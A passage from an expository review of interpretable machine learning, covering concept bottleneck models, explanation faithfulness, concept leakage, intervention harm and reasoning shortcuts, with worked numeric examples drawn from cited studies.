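Sokol and Vogt conclude that transparency is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, is transparent at any size, but nobody can take in a very large one. Someone has to extract the part that matters for a given case, which is post-hoc processing. Trees can also mislead readers. Sokol and Vogt cite a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues in which people tended to pick the feature in the first question as the most important, which is not always correct. Even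 a short weighted sum doesn't help if readers can't understand its features. Since a linear bottleneck is also a weighted sum, its value to a reader depends on what its concepts mean.

### Accuracy and models already in use

Post-hoc methods work on models already in use and leave their predictions unchanged. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) gives the usual summary of the trade-off: post-hoc methods are unobtrusive but may be unfaithful, while ante-hoc methods are more faithful but may reduce accuracy.

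Rudin calls it a myth that an interpretable model must be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin also argues more generally that a limited amount of data usually allows many different models to perform almost equally well, and that the larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include an interpretable one.

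This is plausible for tables of meaningful features, such as age and prior offences. For images, the set would have to include a model that uses concepts people recognise, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models lost accuracy on birds but not on knee x-rays. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. That rule would still allow post-hoc explanations where no such model exists.

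When developers know the relevant concepts in advance, training the model on them has clear advantages. Koh and colleagues also tried using linear classifiers to recover the concepts from an ordinary network. The recovered values had an average correlation of 0.72 with the annotations, compared with 0.84 for bottleneck models. Users cannot correct concepts in the ordinary network as they can in a bottleneck model, because even when a classifier detects a concept well, it is unclear how to change only that concept in the network's representation.

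### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Rudin mentions a chest x-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable", which identified the type of x-ray machine. Rudin thinks an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, would have exposed the problem. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether post-hoc explanations expose such problems.

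They trained networks to estimate age group from hand x-rays, grade arthritis from knee x-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a misleading cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every picture with a certain label. To test whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had given other labels. They counted a network as defective if this changed its answer to the cue's label more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for every cue.

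For the hand x-rays, a radiologist marked the bone regions that doctors inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and Adebayo and colleagues computed TCAV scores for these regions and for the added cues. The cue scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but TCAV had trouble detecting reliance on the blur. The bone-region scores did not differ significantly between normal and defective networks, so they would not have warned someone who didn't think to test for a tag.

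They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who had no warning about misleading cues, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with TCAV, a saliency map or a list of influential training pictures. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who had been told about possible cues, the median stayed at 3 with the other two methods but fell to 2 with TCAV, the only method that led people to reject the classifier.

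*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and concludes that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. Methods that discover concepts automatically, such as ACE, could also help. Adebayo and colleagues expect ACE to find a tag but not a blur, because a tag forms a separate segment of the picture.

An ante-hoc model would not necessarily do better. If a bottleneck model has concepts only for the bones, its encoder could still use the tag to predict the values of those concepts. The bird experiment with shuffled backgrounds suggests that this risk is real, because the bottleneck models still misidentified about half the birds.

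### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

An explanation can help people perform better without being faithful, so their performance does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

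Researchers therefore usually test faithfulness on the model itself, by changing the input and recording how the score responds. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such tests can contradict each other. In their example, a model has four features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the features:

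| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Loss when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Loss when the top two are missing (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test because the features interact, so the effect of removing one depends on which others are present. Predicting the effect of each feature, finding two features that are sufficient for the answer, and finding two that are necessary for it are different tasks.

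Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is incompletely specified. Before testing an explanation, someone has to decide what readers should learn from it, which depends on how it will be used. For example, US lenders who reject an applicant must state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 points to the risk score, though neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method that would split the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But if the record of heavy credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason.

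Shanklin and colleagues analyse explanations based on input features, but concepts can interact in the same way. They don't interact in a bottleneck with a linear label predictor, where setting a concept to zero always changes the score by that concept's contribution. The list of contributions therefore does best on all three tests. A bottleneck with a more complicated label predictor, like the one for the knee x-rays, doesn't have this advantage, even though every answer is still computed from the concepts.

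### Converting a trained network into a bottleneck

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine the two approaches. They take a trained network and find a concept activation vector c_i for each concept, using 50 pairs of example pictures. They then replace the network's representation f(x) with one value per concept,

f(x) · c_i / ‖c_i‖²,

and train a sparse linear label predictor on these values. The example pictures can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to annotate the original training data.

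A second version adds a residual, a linear function of the full representation that corrects the score after the concept-based part is fixed. The table compares both versions with the original networks. For skin lesions, the measure is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
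| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that eight concepts were enough to match the original network on both skin-lesion datasets, HAM10000 and ISIC, but this is a fair description only of the HAM10000 result. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that converted models without a residual are often much less accurate than ordinary networks.

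The concepts-only version is a new model that decides through its concepts, so its explanation is faithful to its own answers but not necessarily to the original network's. On CIFAR-100, the two models' accuracies differ by 18 percentage points, so they must give different answers for at least 18% of the pictures. Using the concepts-only version to explain the original would mean relying on the kind of imitation that Rudin criticises.

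The residual restores most of the accuracy, but *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the drawback as "reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck constraint". Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mainly corrects mistakes, but acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. On CIFAR-100, it must change the answer for at least 16% of the pictures, and the concept list cannot explain the final answer for those pictures. Users can find them by switching the residual off and checking whether the answer changes.

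Bottlenecks that learn their concepts without annotations have the opposite problem. Their computation is ante-hoc because their answers depend on the concepts, but the concepts get their names, such as "diagonal stroke", post-hoc, after training. A wrong name would not change the model's answers, so testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

### Faithfulness and correct meaning are separate

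An explanation can be faithful without its concepts meaning what their names suggest, and vice versa. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Concepts mean what their names say | Concepts mean something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | TCAV identifies "hospital tag" as important for a network that relies on the tag. | A bottleneck determines a shape's position from concepts called "shape" and "size", which also encode position. |
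| **Unfaithful** | An imitation gives race as the reason for a prediction that the original model based on age and criminal history. | A converted skin-lesion model lists "blue-whitish veil", but its direction for that concept is wrong and the residual determines the answer. |

Marconato and colleagues describe the case of the shape's position, which can occur even when people have annotated every shape and size correctly. The skin-lesion case is hypothetical, but it combines two weaknesses that Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge. The residual may dominate, and CLIP, a vision-language model that can supply concept directions from text, is unreliable for specialised concepts such as blue-whitish veils.

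The bottleneck in the table would pass Rudin's test while misleading anyone who took "size" to mean only size.

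## Leakage: concepts that carry more than their names say

Suppose that a concept bottleneck model has to distinguish two bird species, A and B, which both have striped chests. The concept encoder gives "striped chest" a value of 0.91 for every bird of species A and 0.97 for every bird of species B. A reader would take both values to mean "present". But suppose that the label predictor computes the score

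100 × (value of "striped chest") − 94

and answers B if the score is above 0. It gets −3 for species A and 3 for species B, so it identifies every bird correctly from a concept that the two species share. The decimals encode the species.

Rounding both values to 1 removes this channel, because both species then score 6. A user can cause the same effect by accident. If a birdwatcher sees the stripes on a bird of species A and replaces 0.91 with 1, the score rises from −3 to 6. The model then switches from the right species to the wrong one, even though the correction was accurate.

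*Leakage* is information in a concept's representation that does not belong to that concept. Joint training encourages it because the label loss rewards any difference in a concept's value that helps tell species apart, while the concept loss barely penalizes small differences. If a concept is present in two species and the model predicts 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other, the usual cross-entropy losses are 0.09 and 0.03, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5.

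### Defining leakage with mutual information

The mutual information between A and B measures how much someone's uncertainty about B falls when they learn A:

I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A).

Here H(B) is the entropy of B, its uncertainty in bits, and H(B | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit.

Let C_i be the annotation of concept i, Ĉ_i the model's representation of it, and Y the label. Espinosa Zarlenga uses these quantities to define two forms of leakage:

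- *Leakage from the label* means that I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).
- *Leakage between concepts* means that I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) for some other concept j.

The right-hand side of each formula is the amount of information the concept should carry. Stripes may be a real clue to a species or to another concept, so only information beyond that amount counts as leakage.

In the example, if the two species are equally common, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. The annotation "striped chest" is 1 for every bird, so I(C; Y) = 0. The predicted value determines the species, so I(Ĉ; Y) = 1 bit, all of which has leaked from the label. If species B also has a hooked beak and species A doesn't, the predicted value of "striped chest" also determines whether the bird has a hooked beak, which is leakage between concepts.

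The definitions compare total amounts of information, so they can miss a leak. A unit that often predicts its own concept incorrectly loses some of the information it should carry. If it gains an equal amount that it shouldn't carry, the totals match and the definitions don't detect the leak.

### Experiments that revealed the problem

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues computed saliency maps for the concept encoders of trained bottleneck models, to see which pixels each concept's value depended on. They found that encoders could predict a concept accurately while relying on parts of the picture that don't show it. Saliency maps suit this question better than most because it concerns location. Relying on the wrong pixels is not always leakage as the formulas define it, because a model that infers the colour of a bird's wings from its tail may still output exactly the annotated value. Its output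 will be wrong, however, for a bird with an unusual tail.

In the same year, Mahinpei and colleagues found that concepts unrelated to a label could still predict it. When concept values are continuous, such as probabilities or raw scores, the label predictor can extract information from them about other concepts or about the label.

Park turned this finding into a test by shuffling the concept annotations among the training pictures. The combinations of concepts stayed realistic but no longer contained any information about the picture or its label. A model that used only the meaning of its concepts would then have to guess, and guessing among the 100 kinds of object in CIFAR-100 gives 1% accuracy.

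A bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts and Park's own model each scored 1.0%, and a stochastic bottleneck scored 5.0%. A bottleneck with continuous concepts labelled by a vision-language model scored 65.3%, almost as high as with the correct annotations. Its concept names had become arbitrary, but its many continuous values evidently retained enough of the network's representation to identify the object.

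In a test by Marconato and colleagues with dSprites, the values of "shape" and "size" revealed a shape's position. The concept encoder had learned the two concepts from pictures in which the shape was always in the centre. The test pictures showed shapes near the top-right and bottom-left borders, and the label depended on the position. Because the position never varied in training, the encoder had not been required to keep the concept values constant when a shape moved.

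They measure leakage here as the improvement in average log-likelihood over the best predictor that ignores the concept values. They prove that leakage cannot exceed the mutual information between the unnamed factors and the label. For example, at most 1 bit can leak if the label is one of two equally common positions, and no information can leak if the concept units don't respond to position. Because the leakage arose with unfamiliar images, they recommend detecting such images and processing them separately.

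Leakage also occurs with familiar pictures, and researchers disagree about the cause. Havasi and colleagues gave the example of distinguishing cats from dogs with the concepts "tail" and "fur", which both animals have, and argued in 2022 that leakage can occur because a model represents these yes-or-no properties as continuous numbers. Marconato and colleagues reply that the cause is a lack of alignment, since a unit that responded only to fur could not separate cats from dogs even if its values were continuous. The two accounts are compatible, because continuous values can carry extra information and a misaligned encoder adds it.

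### Why concept accuracy stays high

Concept accuracy usually counts a prediction as correct if it falls on the right side of 0.5. In the bird example, 0.91 and 0.97 are both above 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100% even though a full bit leaks.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to contain all the information about its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. A unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

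Their experiment with MPI3D, a set of object images with fully recorded properties, shows how large leakage can be. The label was the object's shape, and the named concepts contained little information about it. Every model predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. An autoregressive bottleneck, which gives its label predictor only yes-or-no values, identified the shape 24.2% of the time, while an ordinary bottleneck did so 99.9% of the time. Most of the ordinary bottleneck's success must have come from information that the concept names don't cover, and this could not be detected from concept accuracy.

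Measuring concept accuracy can reveal some leakage once the values are rounded to yes or no. If species A and species B both have striped chests, a yes-or-no value for "striped chest" can separate them only if it is wrong for one of them. Continuous values can carry the same information without any errors.

### Side channels

Some models are designed to let information bypass their concepts. Their label predictor has the form f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ contains the concept values and ψ(x) is a *side channel*, a set of numbers computed from the input that need not stand for named concepts. Examples include the residual in a converted bottleneck and the unnamed units in Steerling. Mahinpei and colleagues proposed the hybrid bottleneck, which places unnamed units beside the named ones.

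Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as leakage because they also give the label predictor information that the concepts lack. But with a side channel, the named units can still represent the concepts they are named after, and a user can switch the channel off. When the extra information is inside the value of "striped chest", or inside the vector that a concept embedding model uses for it, the user cannot separate it from the concept so easily.

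### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

Rounding each concept to yes or no produces a *hard* concept. Park compared otherwise similar bottlenecks with continuous and hard concepts. Hard concepts lowered label accuracy from 67.5% to 67.3% on CUB, from 69.6% to 68.8% on CIFAR-10 (images of ten kinds of object), and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. These drops are small, but the MPI3D result shows that they can be very large when the vocabulary contains little information about the label.

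Independent training also limits leakage, because a label predictor that has seen only 0s and 1s never learns what the decimals mean.

Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training objective that reduces I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that unit Z_j contains about the input X beyond concept j itself. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to penalising the squared distance between the unit's raw score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The values 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to raw scores of 2.31 and 3.48. The penalty pulls both towards 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, and this removes the difference between the species. Random noise added to each unit during training makes any small remaining difference harder to use.

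The fixed target also gives corrections a definite meaning. In a bottleneck that uses raw scores, a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite score. Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training, a practical choice with little theoretical basis.

To see how much leakage remains, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties out of the vocabulary and tried to recover them from the representation. For an unnamed property N, they calculate

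[H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N),

with one classifier that predicts N from the annotated concepts C and another that also receives the representation Z. If N has an entropy of 1 bit, the concepts alone leave 0.8 bits of uncertainty and the representation reduces this to 0.5, the result is 30%. The table gives this leftover information for properties related to the label, together with label accuracy.

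| Model | MPI3D: leftover | MPI3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leftover | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CUB: leftover | CUB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Autoregressive, hard concepts | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

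The strong penalty removed all the leftover information on MPI3D, but also nearly all of the model's useful accuracy. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, it barely reduced the leftover information and lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when the pictures vary a lot. They see the lower accuracy as a sign that the model relies less on information outside its concepts, not as a defect. That is reasonable for someone who wants a complete explanation, but a doctor choosing between two models would also consider the extra mistakes.

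For hard concepts, the measured leftover information is as high as in an ordinary bottleneck because the measurement uses the representation before rounding. The label predictor receives only the rounded values, so most of that information does not affect the prediction.

Representations also retained information that didn't help predict the label. On Shapes3D, another set of computer-generated scenes, the ordinary bottleneck kept 20.6% of the information about orientation. Because orientation was irrelevant to the label, even a weak penalty reduced this to zero.

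### Comparing the measures

No single measure covers every kind of leakage, and each requires something that a developer may not have.

| Measure | What it compares | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Information in the unit and in the annotation | Estimates that are difficult for long vectors | A leak that errors in the concept offset |
| Gain over guessing (Marconato and colleagues) | Prediction of the label with and without the concept values | A label that the named concepts should not reveal | Leakage in ordinary tasks, where the concepts are meant to be informative |
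| Shuffled annotations (Park) | Accuracy after training on shuffled concepts, and chance | Retraining the model | Whether the model trained on correct annotations leaks |
| Correcting every concept (Park) | Accuracy before and after all corrections | Correct values for every concept | Leaks that corrections leave intact |
| Leftover information (Almudévar and colleagues) | Prediction of an unnamed property with and without the representation | Annotations of that property | Properties that nobody annotated |

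The shuffling test shows what a design can do, while the other measures apply to a particular trained model. Correcting every concept is the closest to practical use. If accuracy falls when all the concept values are right, the label predictor must have been using something in the predicted values besides the concepts themselves. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still be using other information, because a side channel remains in place during corrections and a model that relies on it heavily may still improve.

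Almudévar and colleagues looked for substitutes that need only the annotations a developer already has. One is a similarity score between the representation and the concept annotations. Another checks whether the units are more strongly related to one another than the annotated concepts are. Across five datasets, both scores' rankings of models agreed well with rankings by leftover information, with absolute correlations of 0.71 to 0.95 for the similarity score and 0.66 to 0.90 for the other. A standard disentanglement score was less consistent, at 0.43 to 0.99. A developer could use the first two scores to choose the strength of the penalty, but they are indirect evidence about properties outside the vocabulary.

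### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga rejects the goal of removing all leakage because a strict bottleneck loses accuracy when its vocabulary is incomplete, and developers cannot identify in advance every concept a task will require.

To measure this loss, Espinosa Zarlenga reduced the CUB vocabulary to 22 concepts by keeping 7 of the 28 groups of attributes. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid bottleneck with 500 unnamed units, trained to respond to corrections, identified 73.3%. The two predicted the named concepts about equally well: given one picture with a concept and one without it, they ranked the picture with the concept higher 93.9% and 93.7% of the time, respectively.

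Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Suppose that the representation of each concept, Ĉ_i, consists of a part C̄_i that changes when a user corrects the concept and a residual part R_i that doesn't. Let R be all the residual parts together, and let the subscript −i mean "all concepts except i". The conditions are:

- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual contains all the information about the label that the input has and the named concepts lack.
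- *Localisation*: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). What a concept contributes to the label is in the part that the user can change.

If a model identifies reptiles but "scales" is not one of its named concepts, sufficiency requires the residual to contain the information about scales. Localisation requires that the residual not contain a second copy of any named concept. Otherwise, the label predictor could use that copy, and a user's correction to the named concept would not change the prediction.

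To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, L_int, to the training objective. It is the label loss after every predicted concept has been replaced by its annotation. If corrections affect only the concept part and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of this loss is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The data determine H(Y | C), so the model can reduce the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition.

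The derivation assumes localisation and so cannot establish it. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, 22 units of an ordinary network were overwritten with concept annotations during training, but there was no concept loss. Those units still came to track the concepts, ranking a picture with the concept above one without it 80.8% of the time.

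L_int also made several previously unresponsive leaky models respond to corrections, and it changed which concepts mattered to the hybrid bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the hybrid's five largest weights for each species with those of the independent bottleneck. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same with L_int, and 2.01 without it. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.45.

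Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that critics have not specified a sense of "interpretable" in which such a model is worse. The comparison of weights is good evidence that the model uses its named concepts sensibly, but it doesn't measure the combined contribution of the 500 unnamed units, whose many small weights can outweigh five large ones. The hybrid is almost 26 points more accurate than the independent bottleneck, and the named concepts alone are unlikely to explain that gain.

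Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when the vocabulary is incomplete. The second point blurs the difference between explaining the correct label and explaining the model's answer. A strict bottleneck with 22 concepts cannot explain why a bird belongs to its species, but its concept values determine its answer, even when that answer is wrong. The hybrid bottleneck is more accurate, but its concepts explain its answers less completely. The better choice depends on whether the user mainly needs the label or needs to check how the model reached it.

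### When a correct correction makes the answer worse

The birdwatcher who changed 0.91 to 1 made the model's answer worse with accurate information. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call this *intervention harm*. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors. Let R_S be the average label loss after someone corrects the set of concepts S and leaves any side channel unchanged, and let R_∅ be the loss with no corrections. The harm is

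η(S) = R_S − R_∅.

The correction is harmful if η(S) is positive. The harm is *partial* if S contains only some of the concepts and *endpoint* if it contains all of them.

Verghese and colleagues prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting both the sufficiency and localisation conditions. For every ε > 0 and M > 0, they can construct a model that meets the localisation condition exactly, misses the sufficiency condition by less than ε, and has η greater than M.

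The construction has one named concept C and one unnamed factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The model predicts C wrongly with a small probability p. Its side channel Z is 0 if the predicted value of C equals U, and 1 if they differ. The label predictor can therefore work out U from Z and the concept value, but only if it uses the same predicted value of C that went into Z.

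Take b = 10 and a case in which C is 1 and U is 0, so the true label is 1. The model wrongly predicts that C is 0.

| | Concept value | Side channel | Inferred U | Predicted label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 100 |

The correction fixes the concept but leaves the side channel unchanged, so the label predictor now infers the wrong value of U. If p is 0.01, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1, even though sufficiency fails by only 0.08 bits out of 1. A smaller p brings the model closer to sufficiency, and a larger b increases the harm.

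The harm can grow without limit because the label is a number with no upper bound. If answers were scored only as right or wrong, the correction in this example would not change the model's accuracy, because the model is wrong in the same 1% of cases before and after. The theorem also applies only to the two conditions, not to L_int itself. With only one concept to correct, L_int would penalise this model directly, because it measures the loss after that correction.

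With many concepts, L_int leaves a gap. A model with 50 concepts has 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections, about 10¹⁵, and L_int considers only the one in which a user corrects everything. Real users are likely to correct a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a loss that penalises each step that makes the answer worse:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ_(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ_S)],

where ℓ_S is the label loss for one example after corrections to the set S, and i is the next concept that a user corrects. If a correction lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, the penalty is zero. During training, they sample a random set of corrections and a random next step. They let L_mono adjust the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, so that the model cannot avoid the penalty by making its concepts less accurate.

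The simulations used five named concepts, few enough to check every set and every order of corrections. Without either loss, 84% of the possible orders included a harmful step. With L_int, correcting all five concepts helped on average, but correcting only some of them could still do harm. Adding L_mono reduced the largest such harm by up to 99.7%.

They then trained 240 hybrid bottlenecks on CUB, using 80 different sets of 50 attributes, and tested each model with 512 random orders of correction. They estimated that these sets left between 60% and 86% of the uncertainty about the species unexplained. The sets that left more unexplained tended to produce more harm.

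L_int alone reduced endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting all 50 concepts now helped. But 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a state that was worse than no correction. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4% and the largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Label accuracy hardly changed, at 77.9% with neither loss, 78.2% with L_int alone and 78.1% with both. Concept predictions became slightly less accurate than with neither loss.

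The percentages make the problem look more serious than the sizes of the loss increases do. Verghese and colleagues count an order as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any point. An increase of 0.0054 means the probability of the correct species typically falls by about half a percent of its value. But these are averages over the test pictures, so a correction could still do much more damage to the prediction for a particular picture.

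Correcting concepts can also do harm in models without a side channel. Changing one concept but not a related one can produce a combination that was absent from the label predictor's training data. Park found that a stochastic bottleneck, which updates related concepts automatically, became less accurate after the first few corrections on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Park attributes this to updates that change the other concepts too much, sometimes in the wrong direction.

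All these experiments assume that the user is right. When Park had a simulated user answer wrongly 20% of the time, the average accuracy of Park's model on CUB over the whole series of corrections fell from about 99% to 82%. Accuracy recovered to 94% when the model accounted for the error rate, because it could discount answers that didn't fit the rest. In practice, a developer would have to estimate that rate.

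Espinosa Zarlenga and Verghese and colleagues agree on more than the theorem suggests. Both consider incomplete vocabularies normal, accept leakage as a way to preserve accuracy, and find that L_int makes full correction more useful. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that no property of the representation can guarantee useful corrections, because the label predictor also has to respond to them properly. Verghese and colleagues later prove how badly the predictor can respond, and they set a stricter test for calling leakage benign that considers every partial correction as well as the final one.

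## Reasoning shortcuts: right answers through wrong concepts

Leakage adds information to a concept, but a concept can also carry too little information, and rounding its values doesn't fix that. Suppose a model is given pictures of two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. Its concepts are the two digits, each with a value from 0 to 9. The training data include the label "odd" or "even" for each pair, but no labels for the individual digits.

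Suppose a model identifies two digits and uses them to predict whether their sum is odd or even. If it maps every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, it still predicts the right label for every possible pair. For a 4 and a 7, it predicts "odd", which is correct, because 0 + 1 and 4 + 7 are both odd. But the explanation gives the digits as 0 and 1, and the model's "0" stands for five different digits.

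The example comes from Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. A *reasoning shortcut* is a solution that gets the training labels right through concepts with unintended meanings. Researchers have studied shortcuts mainly in neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network predicts the concepts and logical rules determine the label. In DeepProbLog, one of these systems, the probability of label y for picture x is

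p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all concept combinations c for which the rule gives y.

Fifty of the 100 possible pairs of digits have an odd sum. For a picture of a 4 and a 7, training rewards the network for the total probability it gives to those 50 pairs. The reward is the same whether the probability goes to (4, 7), (0, 1) or (9, 2). More pictures wouldn't help, because the parity model already gets every label right.

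### Pedestrians and red lights

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) gives an example from driving. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its network learns from dashcam pictures labelled only "stop" or "go", and comes to report "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian or a red light. The car still stops at the right times, so training doesn't correct the mistake, even if the pictures include every combination of pedestrians and lights.

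The explanations are wrong, however. When the car stops for a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights, the network gives "red light" as the reason. This does no harm if the car only needs to stop correctly. But suppose a developer reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is present. The network reports a pedestrian as a red light, so the rule allows the ambulance to keep driving.

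Safety checks can fail for the same reason. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is active, but this doesn't guarantee that the car stops for people, because the concept may stay inactive when someone is on the road.

### Intended semantics

In many concept bottleneck models, the label predictor is also learned, so both halves can go wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore define correctness for the two together. Let g be the true concept values, α(g) the values that the model assigns to them, β the model's label predictor and β* the correct rule. The model has the *intended semantics* if

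α(g) = ψ(π(g)) and β(c) = β*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))),

where π changes the order of the concepts and ψ replaces each concept's values with other values, one for one. The label predictor must undo both changes before it applies the correct rule.

For example, a model might label every 3 as "4" and every 4 as "3". For a picture of a 3 and a 2, its concept values are 4 and 2, whose sum is even. If the label predictor has learned to treat "4" as a 3, it still outputs "odd", and the model has the intended semantics. Someone with a few annotated digits can discover the swap and rename the values. Renaming can't repair the parity model, because its "0" stands for five different digits.

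This condition is looser than alignment, which also requires a unit's value to rise or fall steadily with the person's concept.

A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a model that fits the training labels as well as possible but whose concepts, label predictor or both lack the intended semantics. For example, if the training pictures never show an even digit followed by an odd one, a model can reduce each digit to its parity (0 for even, 1 for odd) and subtract the second from the first. The result is 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, which matches every training label. For a 4 followed by a 7, the result is −1, which is not a valid label.

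### Counting the shortcuts

The shortcuts in a small version of the task can be counted by hand. Suppose only the digits 0 to 3 occur, the developer supplies the correct rule, and the network reads both digits the same way. The labels stay right if the network reads each even digit as 0 or 2 and each odd digit as 1 or 3, which allows 2⁴ = 16 mappings. They also stay right if it reads each even digit as 1 or 3 and each odd digit as 0 or 2, which allows 16 more. The network can also swap the two positions, which doubles the total to 64. One of these is the intended reading, so the other 63 are shortcuts. With all ten digits, the same calculation gives about 39 million shortcuts.

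If the model also has to learn the rule, the number for four digits rises to about 111,000. Bortolotti and colleagues cite 64 and about 100,000 in their text for digits 0 to 4, but the hand calculation shows that these figures are for digits 0 to 3. The table gives their approximate counts for vocabularies of different sizes.

| Number of digits | Shortcuts, rule supplied | Joint shortcuts, rule learned | Joint shortcuts, equivalent rules counted once |
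|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 5 | 370 | 116 million | 1,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

Most of the joint shortcuts are duplicates. With four digits, a rule must label 16 pairs of values, but a parity model uses only two values, and so only four pairs. The labels for the other 12 pairs can be anything, so the same shortcut is counted 2¹² = 4,096 times. The last column removes these duplicates. By that count, learning the rule doubles the number of shortcuts for four digits and multiplies it by 16 for eight. None of these counts gives the probability that training will end in a shortcut, which also depends on which solutions are easiest for a network to learn.

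### When labels are enough

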